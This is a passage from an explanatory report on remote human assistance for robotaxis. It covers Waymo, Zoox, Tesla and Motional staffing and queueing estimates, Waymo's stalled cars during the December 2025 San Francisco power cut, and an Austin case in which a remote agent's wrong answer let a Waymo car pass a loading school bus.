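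McNamara also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how the ADS performs. This is hard to reconcile with citing a fall in requests per mile as a result of the system's improvement. His better argument is that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests by itself, so a count of requests greatly overstates how often a person contributes.

The size of the overstatement depends on what "vast majority" means. If the ADS resolves nine requests in ten itself, there are ten requests for every answer. An answer every 5.7 miles would then correspond to a request every 0.6 miles, and an answer every 113 miles to a request every 11. If it resolves 99 in 100, there are 100 requests for every answer.

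Agents can also spend time on requests that the ADS resolves itself. In many cases, an agent has probably opened the request and begun to look before the car resolves it. The table assumes that agents spend all their busy time on requests they answer. If they spent a third of it on requests that the car resolved first, the cars would travel one and a half times as far between answers in every row.

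### A partial count from California

California collects a number that comes closer to measuring how often humans help the cars. The CPUC has companies report "stoppage events", in which a car is stopped when it should be moving. According to Waymo's January filing, a stop counts if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, such as help from a remote agent.

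*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 "remote assistance stops" in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. This is one stop about every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. These stops are probably the commission's stoppage events, or only those in which a remote agent helped.

If so, the count omits any answer that reached a car while it was still moving or got it moving again within two minutes, which would exclude most of the brief exchanges Waymo describes. The count may also include some stops in which the car did not need a person. Waymo told the commission that it could not always tell whether a car had needed help without an expert reviewing each case.

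The long stops would probably take up only a small part of the agents' time. At 340 miles per agent-hour and one long stop every 206 miles, each agent would handle between one and two an hour. At two minutes each, these stops would fill about 5 or 6 percent of a shift, and at five minutes each, about 14 percent. The estimate is rough because it applies a California rate from the summer to a worldwide staffing figure from February. It suggests that agents spend most of their shift handling shorter requests, doing other tasks or waiting.

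The rate of long stops per mile was the same in the second and third quarters. This doesn't contradict Waymo's claim that requests per mile are falling, because two quarters is a short period and long stops are only part of total requests. Long stops may also include many of the hardest cases, which could be the slowest to improve.

Hubbard concludes that remote help grows with miles driven rather than rides given. Cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Rides fell 3 percent while miles rose 18 percent, so stops per ride rose even though the cars stopped no more often per mile.

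### A growing fleet

Waymo had 4,000 cars by October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It intended to pay for some of the new cars with $5 billion it had recently borrowed. Waymo reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, and it was already providing more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

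Stumpf also writes that a larger fleet will need teleoperators to steer cars out of traffic jams. Waymo says its agents do not do this and that the 2 mph prompt is only for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder.

Waymo appears not to have published a newer figure than February's count of about 70 agents on duty. If that number had not changed by October, the ratio would have been 57 cars to one agent. Keeping February's ratio of 43 to one would have required 93 agents on duty in October, and would require about 467 for 20,000 cars. Staffing 467 desks at 4.2 people each would take nearly 2,000 workers.

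Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car as requests become rarer, and a larger pool of agents can also stay busier without longer waits. To cover 20,000 cars with the same 70 agents, Waymo would have to cut the agent time per car by 85 percent. If it cut that time by half, it would still need more than 230 agents on duty.

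## Zoox, Tesla and Motional: other ways to divide the work

When remote advice can't free a Waymo car, an employee can get in and drive it away. Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, so an employee can't do the same. In July 2024 Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, said a stuck car would have to be towed if remote assistance failed, according to Fortune (2024). An unanswered request can therefore cause more trouble for Zoox than for Waymo.

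Zoox is much smaller than Waymo. It had a test fleet of about 50 robotaxis in Las Vegas and San Francisco in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026 it had 105, and it recalled all of them that month because their software might not detect heavy smoke (Carrier Management, 2026). It began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) first reported how the company had judged the cars ready.

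### What a Zoox tactician does

Zoox calls its remote assistance TeleGuidance. In its March 2026 letter to Markey, the company said the tool lets tacticians see and hear what the ADS detects and check what it is about to do. A tactician might assess the scene for the ADS or suggest a path.

The New York Times described the second case in a 2024 article quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*. When a car comes to an unfamiliar construction zone, a message appears on a technician's screen. The technician uses a mouse to draw a new route around the construction, and the car receives it.

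NextDraft asked whether this makes the robotaxi a remote-control car. Under the J3016 definitions it does not, because the line only determines where the car should go and the ADS still does the driving.

The line is still a substantial contribution. Zoox's *Motion Planning Engineer, TeleGuidance*, a job advertisement, calls the tactician's input "human sensor" data, which the planning software combines with its other information in real time. It also calls TeleGuidance "an integral part of the self-driving stack", meaning the layers of software that drive the car. Yet Zoox told Markey that its ADS can operate fully without a connection to TeleGuidance. The two descriptions are compatible if "operate" means staying safe, which includes pulling over beside a construction site without getting the passenger to their destination.

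In its safety case framework, Zoox (2026) explains how it accounts for mistakes by tacticians. The company estimates how many miles its cars will drive per collision, injury and death, and compares the results with those of human drivers on similar roads. The estimates include the risk that a tactician makes an error or the TeleGuidance tool malfunctions. Zoox also analyzes how guidance could go wrong, and uses the resulting scenarios to design the tool and to train and test tacticians.

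This is more candid than Zoox's claim, also made to Markey, that the car will refuse unsafe advice. If the ADS caught every bad suggestion, tactician error would add no risk. Zoox has a second system that uses its own perception software to check whether a planned path is safe, but a path can be free of obstacles and still be the wrong one. Zoox's public summary of the framework gives no figure for tactician error, so outsiders can't tell whether the company considers it a large or negligible risk. Axios cautions that the framework rests on Zoox's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

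The main measure counts collisions, injuries and deaths, so it also leaves out most of the harm that slow answers cause, such as a robotaxi blocking a street for ten minutes. Zoox says it tracks other operational safety measures separately.

### Monitoring the fleet, or waiting for a request

Zoox told Markey that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but said in the next sentence that tacticians are not "in the loop" until the automated driving system sends them a request. Waymo had been much clearer that its agents do not watch over vehicles.

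The two statements could both be true if the team monitors the state of the fleet, such as which cars have stopped, and opens a car's video only on request. Different people might also do the two jobs. Another job advertisement, Zoox's *Manager / Senior Manager, Command & Control Operations*, describes a "Fusion Center" with three teams, whose work includes guiding cars and looking after riders.

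But federal conditions required Zoox's staff to do more than answer requests. The robotaxi lacks equipment that federal safety standards require, so Zoox needed an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA (2025) granted one for free demonstration rides, on the condition that the cars operate only while a trained remote assistant was on duty. The assistant had to be attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle stop, remain stopped or pull over. Zoox was operating under this exemption when it wrote to Markey.

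A tactician therefore had to be able to act before the ADS requested help. One person could not closely watch video from 50 cars, so the condition probably required only that someone be available for every car. The need for a stop may also come from outside. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) tells emergency responders to reach a remote operator by telephone or through the two-way audio system on the car's doors.

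NHTSA used the J3016 definitions and treated this duty as remote assistance. Zoox's letter most likely means that tacticians oversee the fleet and can order a stop, but do not normally watch a car drive. If some do watch a car, ready to stop it, they would be remote drivers under the stricter British definition, even if they never drew a line on a screen.

The exemption also required Zoox to file monthly reports of each "unplanned input" that a person gave to keep a trip going or to resolve a situation the ADS could not manage, including simple confirmations. Zoox also had to report how many miles each vehicle had driven, so NHTSA could calculate the miles driven per input. Kyle Vogt never gave that rate for Cruise, and Zoox did not give it to Markey.

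Even this count would have been incomplete, because NHTSA defined an unplanned input as one at a time or place that the company had not planned before the trip. If Zoox had arranged in advance for a tactician to help at a difficult junction, that help would apparently not have counted.

Zoox's demonstration exemption expired in August 2026, and a commercial exemption replaced it. Under the new exemption, NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can revise as Zoox's technology matures. Zoox must still report crashes and inappropriate stops, according to Carrier Management.

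### Taking cars out of service

Zoox has more than one TeleGuidance center and monitors the tacticians' workload at each one in real time. If they become too busy, it can transfer sessions to another center, bring in more tacticians, or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

Under the formula for busy agents, halving the number of cars on the road halves the tacticians' work. A company can quickly stop sending out cars, while improving its software takes longer and hurrying tacticians invites mistakes.

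A small company that loses a third of its tacticians may have to withdraw more than a third of its cars. Suppose 100 cars each send two requests an hour, and each request occupies a tactician for 30 seconds, so that 1.7 tacticians are busy on average. By the Erlang C formula, with three on duty, about 30 percent of requests have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is 7 seconds. If one of the three is absent, about 76 percent of requests have to wait, and the average wait rises to 68 seconds. To get back to 30 percent, the company would have to withdraw 44 of its 100 cars.

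These numbers are invented. Zoox has not published how many tacticians it employs, how many cars each one covers, or how busy they must be before it withdraws cars. NHTSA removed the specific limits on remote operations from the public copy of its 2025 letter because Zoox had asked for confidentiality.

Staffing will matter more if Zoox adds the full 2,500 vehicles a year that its new exemption allows for two years. At Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent, 2,500 cars would need 58 tacticians on duty. At Cruise's ratio of 15 to 20, they would need 125 to 167. With 4.2 employees per desk, Zoox would need a total staff of roughly 240 to 700. NHTSA requires all of Zoox's remote operators to be in the United States, so the company can't staff half its desks from the Philippines as Waymo does.

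Zoox would rather lose fares than run more cars than its remote tacticians can support. This policy is good evidence that its service depends on them, although an individual car can reach a safe stop without their help.

### Remote driving as a last resort

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, gives its remote operators more power over the car. In its letter to Markey, the company described three levels of intervention. Operators can give the car advice or change its path. They can also send it specific commands, such as rebooting a system, unlocking a door or moving slowly a short distance forward or backward. If all else fails, they can take direct control.

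Tesla says direct control is for rare cases in which a car has stopped somewhere awkward and would otherwise have to wait for an employee or first responder to move it. An operator can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says direct control can begin only when the car is stationary. In either case, an operator can't take over a car that is moving with traffic. The ADS has to grant access, and the system first checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition.

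This is remote driving under J3016, however slow and brief it is. Suppose a child steps in front of a car that an operator is driving remotely at 10 miles an hour. If the operator takes a second to react, and transmitting the video and the braking command takes another half second, the car travels 22 feet before it begins to brake. At 2 miles an hour, it travels about 4 feet. If the operator had only suggested a path, the ADS would be monitoring the road for the child itself. Tesla does not say in its letter whether the ADS can still brake for an obstacle while an operator is driving.

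Direct control does not by itself put the car below Level 4, because the car can still reach a minimal risk condition on its own before an operator moves it. Waymo's roadside crews also drive stuck cars, though from the driver's seat. The Level 4 classification would be more doubtful if Tesla's operators regularly drove cars past obstacles to complete trips, a situation close to Barbara Wendling's example of the joystick and the double-parked vehicle. How often they take over therefore matters, but Tesla did not disclose it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, calls this omission "especially concerning" for the same reason.

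Futurism's *Assuming Control* contrasted Tesla's direct control with Waymo's advice, but Zoox also had a form of remote driving. NHTSA's 2025 letter allowed Zoox to drive its robotaxis remotely for recovery, repositioning and other short tasks in the field, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation". Zoox's statement to Markey that its tacticians do not "tele-drive" can also be true, because the Rovebot driver is apparently someone else. NHTSA required Zoox to have field staff ready to go to any car and take control of it in this way. Steering a car with a controller while standing beside it counts as remote driving because the driver is outside the car, but that driver can see the street directly.

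Markey also asked for a description of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional answered that there had been none. Zoox referred him to its federal crash reports. Zoox does not ask NHTSA to keep the narratives in those reports confidential, and the agency publishes them. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter, although the question would cover a collision at 10 miles an hour with an operator in control.

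Any remote assistance figures Tesla published would also depend on whether an employee was in the car. A safety monitor can handle some problems before a remote operator has to, so cars with a monitor may need remote help less often than they would without one. In early 2026, Tesla appeared to have paused its rides without a monitor on board.

### Motional's change in requests

Motional, which is developing a robotaxi service in Las Vegas, told Markey that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary objects blocking the road. By March 2026 the share was about 6 percent. Few of the replies included any figures on how remote help has changed. Motional credits the drop to improvements in how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. It also uses paths its agents have reviewed to train the software to handle similar scenes.

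The 15-fold fall in the share of interactions involving static obstacles doesn't show that the need for help fell by as much. Suppose Motional's cars had 1,000 remote interactions per 100,000 miles in 2022, of which 900 involved static obstacles. Three very different later totals could all give a share of 6 percent.

| Per 100,000 miles | Static obstacles | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
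| 2022 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Later, if everything else stayed the same | 6 | 100 | 106 |
| Later, if the total stayed the same | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Later, if static obstacles stayed the same | 900 | 14,100 | 15,000 |

In the first case, the cars need help about a tenth as often as before. In the second, they need it just as often but for different reasons, perhaps because they now drive in busier places. The third is far-fetched, but it shows that interactions over static obstacles became rarer per mile unless the total rate rose at least 15-fold. Motional's cars have therefore almost certainly become better at getting around static obstacles. Motional did not disclose the total rate, so it is unknown whether the cars need less help overall.

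The remaining requests may also be harder. A parked truck is a fairly well-defined problem that better lane changes can solve. Motional's current examples include unfamiliar traffic controls in pickup areas and emergency scenes, where the car has to work out what people want it to do. Agents might need longer for these, and the workload would then fall more slowly than the number of requests.

Markey's office notes that Motional's cars typically operate with a person on board to supervise them. As with Tesla, that person may resolve some situations that would otherwise reach the remote center, so the mix of requests could change when the cars run without a supervisor on board.

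### When nobody is free

The companies differ least in how contact begins and most in what they have said about a shortage of staff.

| | Zoox | Tesla | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts contact | Usually the ADS; responders can call, and staff must be ready to stop a car | The ADS or a rider | Usually the ADS |
| What remote staff may do | Assess a scene, approve or suggest a path, order a stop | Advise, change the path, send commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Approve or suggest a path, direct the car to move or stop |
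| If nobody is free | Sessions move to another center, more staff log on, or fewer cars run | Requests wait in a queue; Palo Alto backs up Austin | No staffing measure described; the car has usually stopped or slowed before asking |

Motional's command center is constantly connected to its cars, but an agent may not always be available. If a car can't get an answer, it holds a safe position, and the company can send field staff. Tesla has described the queue its operators work from, but hasn't said how long a car may wait in it or what the car does while waiting.

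Zoox is the only one of the three to have told Markey that it will run fewer cars to protect its response times. This helps when a shortage builds up over an hour, such as on a busy evening or when a few tacticians are absent. It helps much less in a sudden emergency, because cars with passengers still have to finish their trips, and a car already stopped in a traffic lane can't return to the depot until someone answers its request.

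## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025: many cars asking at once

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) customers in the city, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic signals went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped short of junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

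Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent that it could proceed and waited at the junction for the answer. The company had introduced these confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the fire, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

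### From the first dark signals to the suspension

Waymo gave a timeline in its January filing with the CPUC. Its cars detected the first dark signals at about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level and agents took longer to reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back. It resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

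In city records, the first trouble comes earlier. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other crews. Emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at around 3 p.m.

Waymo has not explained why requests surged at 5 p.m. rather than noon. The sun set a few minutes before 5, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to interpret. Worsening traffic jams would also have given the cars more reasons to request help.

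Lost connections may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, and presented the stalled cars as an example of what happens when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and has published no figures on lost connections. The power cut probably didn't affect the agents, since none of Waymo's centers is in California.

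### How many cars stalled

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. Waymo counted 1,593 "stoppage events" there, which are stops of at least two minutes that it must report to the CPUC. In more than 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 60 or so, people had to retrieve the car. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

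SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistook stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Cars averaged nearly two long stops each, though some may have had several and others none. Waymo has not disclosed how many different cars stalled, how many stood still at once, or for how long.

Waymo also cautioned that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a crowded merge, but a rough calculation suggests that most did not. In the summer of 2026, its cars in California made about one long stop every 206 miles. If all 829 cars had driven in the affected area for the full 11 hours at 15 miles an hour, they would have covered about 137,000 miles and made about 660 long stops at that rate. The power cut would then account for more than 900 of the 1,593 stops. The true number may be higher because many cars were there for only part of the day. However, long stops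 may also be more common in San Francisco than in the rest of the state.

At a CPUC hearing on January 9, a Waymo lawyer argued that even the raw number of stops was a trade secret, according to CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Waymo voluntarily released the number three weeks later. A Tesla representative said at the same hearing that the power cut had not interrupted rides in Tesla's California cars, which had human drivers. Those drivers could decide whether to cross a dark junction without waiting for remote assistance.

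### Dispatchers on hold

San Francisco's 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first responder hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. SFMTA told the commission that these calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One of them lasted 53 minutes.

An ambulance left at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Seventh and Natoma streets, but a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and 5:55 to ask when a field crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

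At 5:32 p.m. the city sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue in Chinatown and messaged robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of the area. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, about the blocked fire truck. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article, describes five such texts in three hours.

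The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The count is probably too low, because transit controllers and emergency crews had more urgent work than filling in reports. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars themselves, while the city found at least four.

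Waymo told city supervisors in March that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA. The hotline had already failed on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Two days before the power cut, SFMTA (2025) complained to the California DMV that the city's dispatchers and first responders had waited up to 90 minutes for a field response to stopped driverless cars, though it did not name the companies responsible. It also asked the DMV to check whether companies met an upcoming state requirement to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds.

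### What the Erlang C formula assumes

The Erlang C formula needs only the number of agents on duty, *N*, and the load, *a*, which is the average number of busy agents:

chance of waiting = T ÷ (S + T)

T = (a^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(N−1)/(N−1)!

S represents the states of the system in which at least one agent is free, and T those in which all of them are busy. The mean wait, averaged over all requests including those that an agent answers at once, is:

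mean wait = chance of waiting × mean handling time ÷ (N − a)

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that handling times follow an exponential distribution. It also assumes that any agent can take any request, that agents answer requests in order, and that no car leaves the queue before an agent answers. It works only if *a* is smaller than *N*, because otherwise the agents can't keep up and the queue has no stable average.

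The imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars from the first section sends 2,000 requests an hour, and each takes an agent 30 seconds, so *a* is 16.7. With 22 agents on duty, about 15 percent of requests have to wait and the mean wait is 0.9 seconds, so a manager would have little reason to hire more.

Suppose a power cut doubles requests to 4,000 an hour. Each agent can handle 120 an hour, so 22 agents can handle 2,640, and the backlog grows by 1,360 an hour. After ten minutes, more than 200 cars would be waiting.

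The queue would grow more slowly over time, because a car waiting at a junction doesn't send new requests. At four requests an hour each, 660 moving cars would send 2,640 requests an hour, the most the agents can handle. The queue would therefore level off with about 340 of the 1,000 cars stopped, 22 of them with an agent and 318 waiting about seven minutes each. Doubling the requests would stop about a third of the fleet, even though the agents would be answering more requests than on a normal day.

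If requests then returned to normal, the agents would need about 20 minutes to clear the queue. The trouble lasted longer in San Francisco. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, when cars still had to return past unlit traffic signals. The example also leaves out the jams that stopped cars create, which can prompt other cars to request help.

### One cause for many requests

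On a normal day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked truck or traffic cones, so their requests tend to be spread out. If the 1,000 cars' requests are independent, 33 or more sessions will be open at once only about 1/4,000 of the time. A power cut can keep the load at that level for hours because it gives every car in the area the same reason to request help.

Sharing agents between cities gives some protection. Suppose only a quarter of the 1,000 cars are in the area without power and those cars send twice as many requests as usual. The total rises to 2,500 an hour, which 22 agents can just handle, although 73 percent of requests wait and the mean wait is 19 seconds. The backlog grows without limit only when the affected cars send about 2.3 times their normal number. Waymo's situation was roughly similar, since 829 cars were more than a quarter of the 3,000 it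 had two months later.

Waymo hasn't published how many requests its cars sent, but it did count the dark signals they crossed. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken an agent 30 seconds, the total would have been 58 hours of work, or about ten agents for six hours. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February, so the average load over the day might have looked manageable. A backlog could have formed only if a large share of the requests came at once, answers took much longer than 30 seconds, few agents had the right certification, or the jams generated many other requests.

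### Four remedies and what they cost

Waymo could keep more agents on duty. The imaginary fleet would need 41 agents instead of 22 to handle twice the usual requests with about the same chance of waiting. At 4.2 employees per desk, that means about 80 more people, and on normal days the agents would be busy only 41 percent of the time. If requests tripled, 41 agents would still be too few. Mark Gruberg, a board member of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, told the CPUC hearing that it did not seem possible for a company to have enough remote operators for an unexpected emergency. These figures support his view, at least for a company that relies on staffing alone.

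A second remedy is to have the cars request fewer confirmations. If dark signals caused all 2,000 extra requests in the example, the agents could keep up once the cars cut those requests by 68 percent. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have resolved the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without this check.

The change means a car may sometimes enter a junction when an agent would have told it to wait. How serious this is depends on how often agents disagree with the cars. If agents approve 9,999 of every 10,000 requests to cross, the check adds little safety and a lot of delay, but if they refuse one in 50, removing it could be dangerous. Waymo has not published the refusal rate, which would be more useful for judging the change than the number of dark signals its cars crossed.

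The company could also give its software data about outages. If the data show that a whole district has lost power, a car can attribute a dark signal to the outage and has less need to request help. But someone must identify the district quickly and keep the data current. The car must also recognize exceptions within the district. On December 20, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong.

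Finally, a company can take cars off the road, as Zoox does when its tacticians are too busy. In the example, halving the fleet to 500 cars would return requests to 2,000 an hour. But the company loses fares, and the measure takes time to work. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, when many cars were already waiting at junctions.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so agents might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent. Answering requests strictly in the order they arrive could also leave a car that is blocking a fire engine waiting behind 300 that are blocking nobody.

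### What Waymo changed

Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. By the end of January, it had an internal alert for spikes in requests about dark traffic lights, and it could mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would request help less often. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, as saying that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights.

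Jain was speaking at a March 2 hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response programs at Waymo, admitted there that the company had not done well at answering emergency staff. He said it now kept a line of communication open for large-scale events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo had also given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort operational problems by urgency.

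Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. It also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, SFCTA reported, although it had given the worldwide numbers in a letter to Senator Markey two weeks earlier. The supervisors therefore could not tell whether Waymo had added any agents.

### What the city wanted

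City officials welcomed the cooperation but did not think it was enough. Two days after the power cut, Lurie said Waymo needed to be more proactive and had responded only after the city told it about the problems. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the March hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, Futurism reported. Waymo's representatives agreed that first responders should not have to do this work.

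Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking to address, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and the company had already found ways to prevent a repeat. SFMTA disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. It argued that preparing for a larger fleet or a worse disaster mattered more than determining exactly how much harm the cars had done in December.

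In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman similarly argued that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that a company can handle an earthquake. This seems reasonable. Waymo's software changes deal with dark signals, but an earthquake could also block roads, damage the cellular network and send fire engines all over the city, and each of these could cause its own surge of requests.

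The city had observed that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. CPUC staff made one such decision on August 14, 2026, when they approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

### Later emergencies

The December 20 power cut was one of six PG&E outages over the holidays, according to KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis*. Waymo's old procedure had worked in small outages, so a small one would not be much of a test of the new system. There appears to be no public account of how the new system has performed in a large outage.

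Other events have stranded many cars at once for different reasons. Software that recognizes a blackout would not have helped the dozens of Waymo cars that got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park in the north of the city, after the fireworks on July 4, 2026. Some ran out of battery power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

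On November 18, 2026, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo said it had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The reduced fleet still blocked at least one major junction.

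Waymo withdrew all its cars before the next storms, stopping service in San Francisco at 4 a.m. on November 23 with no date for resuming. Lurie said the city appreciated the decision, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. The company could act early because forecasters had predicted the rain. In December 2025, its first warning was the dark traffic signals, and it kept carrying passengers for almost six hours after its cars detected them.

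## The Austin school bus: when the remote answer was wrong

Waymo's cars waited too long for remote agents to respond during the San Francisco power cut. Twenty-three days later, a remote agent gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus while children were boarding. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, is investigating the case as HWY26FH007.

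The NTSB published its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on March 3. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no median. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

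An empty Waymo car heading east was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then illegally passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The stationary Waymo car sent a request with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle illegally passed in the eastbound lane to the car's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car, which had obeyed the law until then, drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. There was no crash.

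The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings. Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or how long the answer took. The three westbound vehicles passed between the car and the bus and may have briefly blocked the cameras' view. A flashing light is dark part of the time, so a quick glance at a video feed can miss it. The agent may also have seen traffic driving by and assumed that the bus wasn't picking anybody up. The agent was also asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could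 answer either. Overseas staffing doesn't explain the answer, since the agent was in Michigan.

### A different fault from the one Waymo recalled

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, but for a fault that did not involve remote agents. The company's filing with federal regulators, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes the fault. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

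Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behavior, all between September 25 and November 14. It installed corrected software between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

On January 12, the car stayed stopped until the agent answered. The corrected part of the software may therefore have worked as Waymo intended. The update also included other, unspecified changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so it is unclear whether asking an agent was a new procedure.

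Austin's school district kept recording violations after the update. In November it reported five more and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). One on January 14 involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB later began looking at another incident from March 25 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

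NHTSA, which can order recalls, had opened its own investigation in October 2025 after a news report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. In November 2026 it opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to check whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

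The NTSB has described an exchange with a remote agent in only one of these incidents. In the others, agents may also have given wrong answers, or the ADS may have made the mistakes alone. The remedy depends on which happened, because correcting the ADS's reasoning about priority vehicles would not stop it from acting on an agent's wrong "No". NHTSA intends to determine what caused the incidents that followed the recall.

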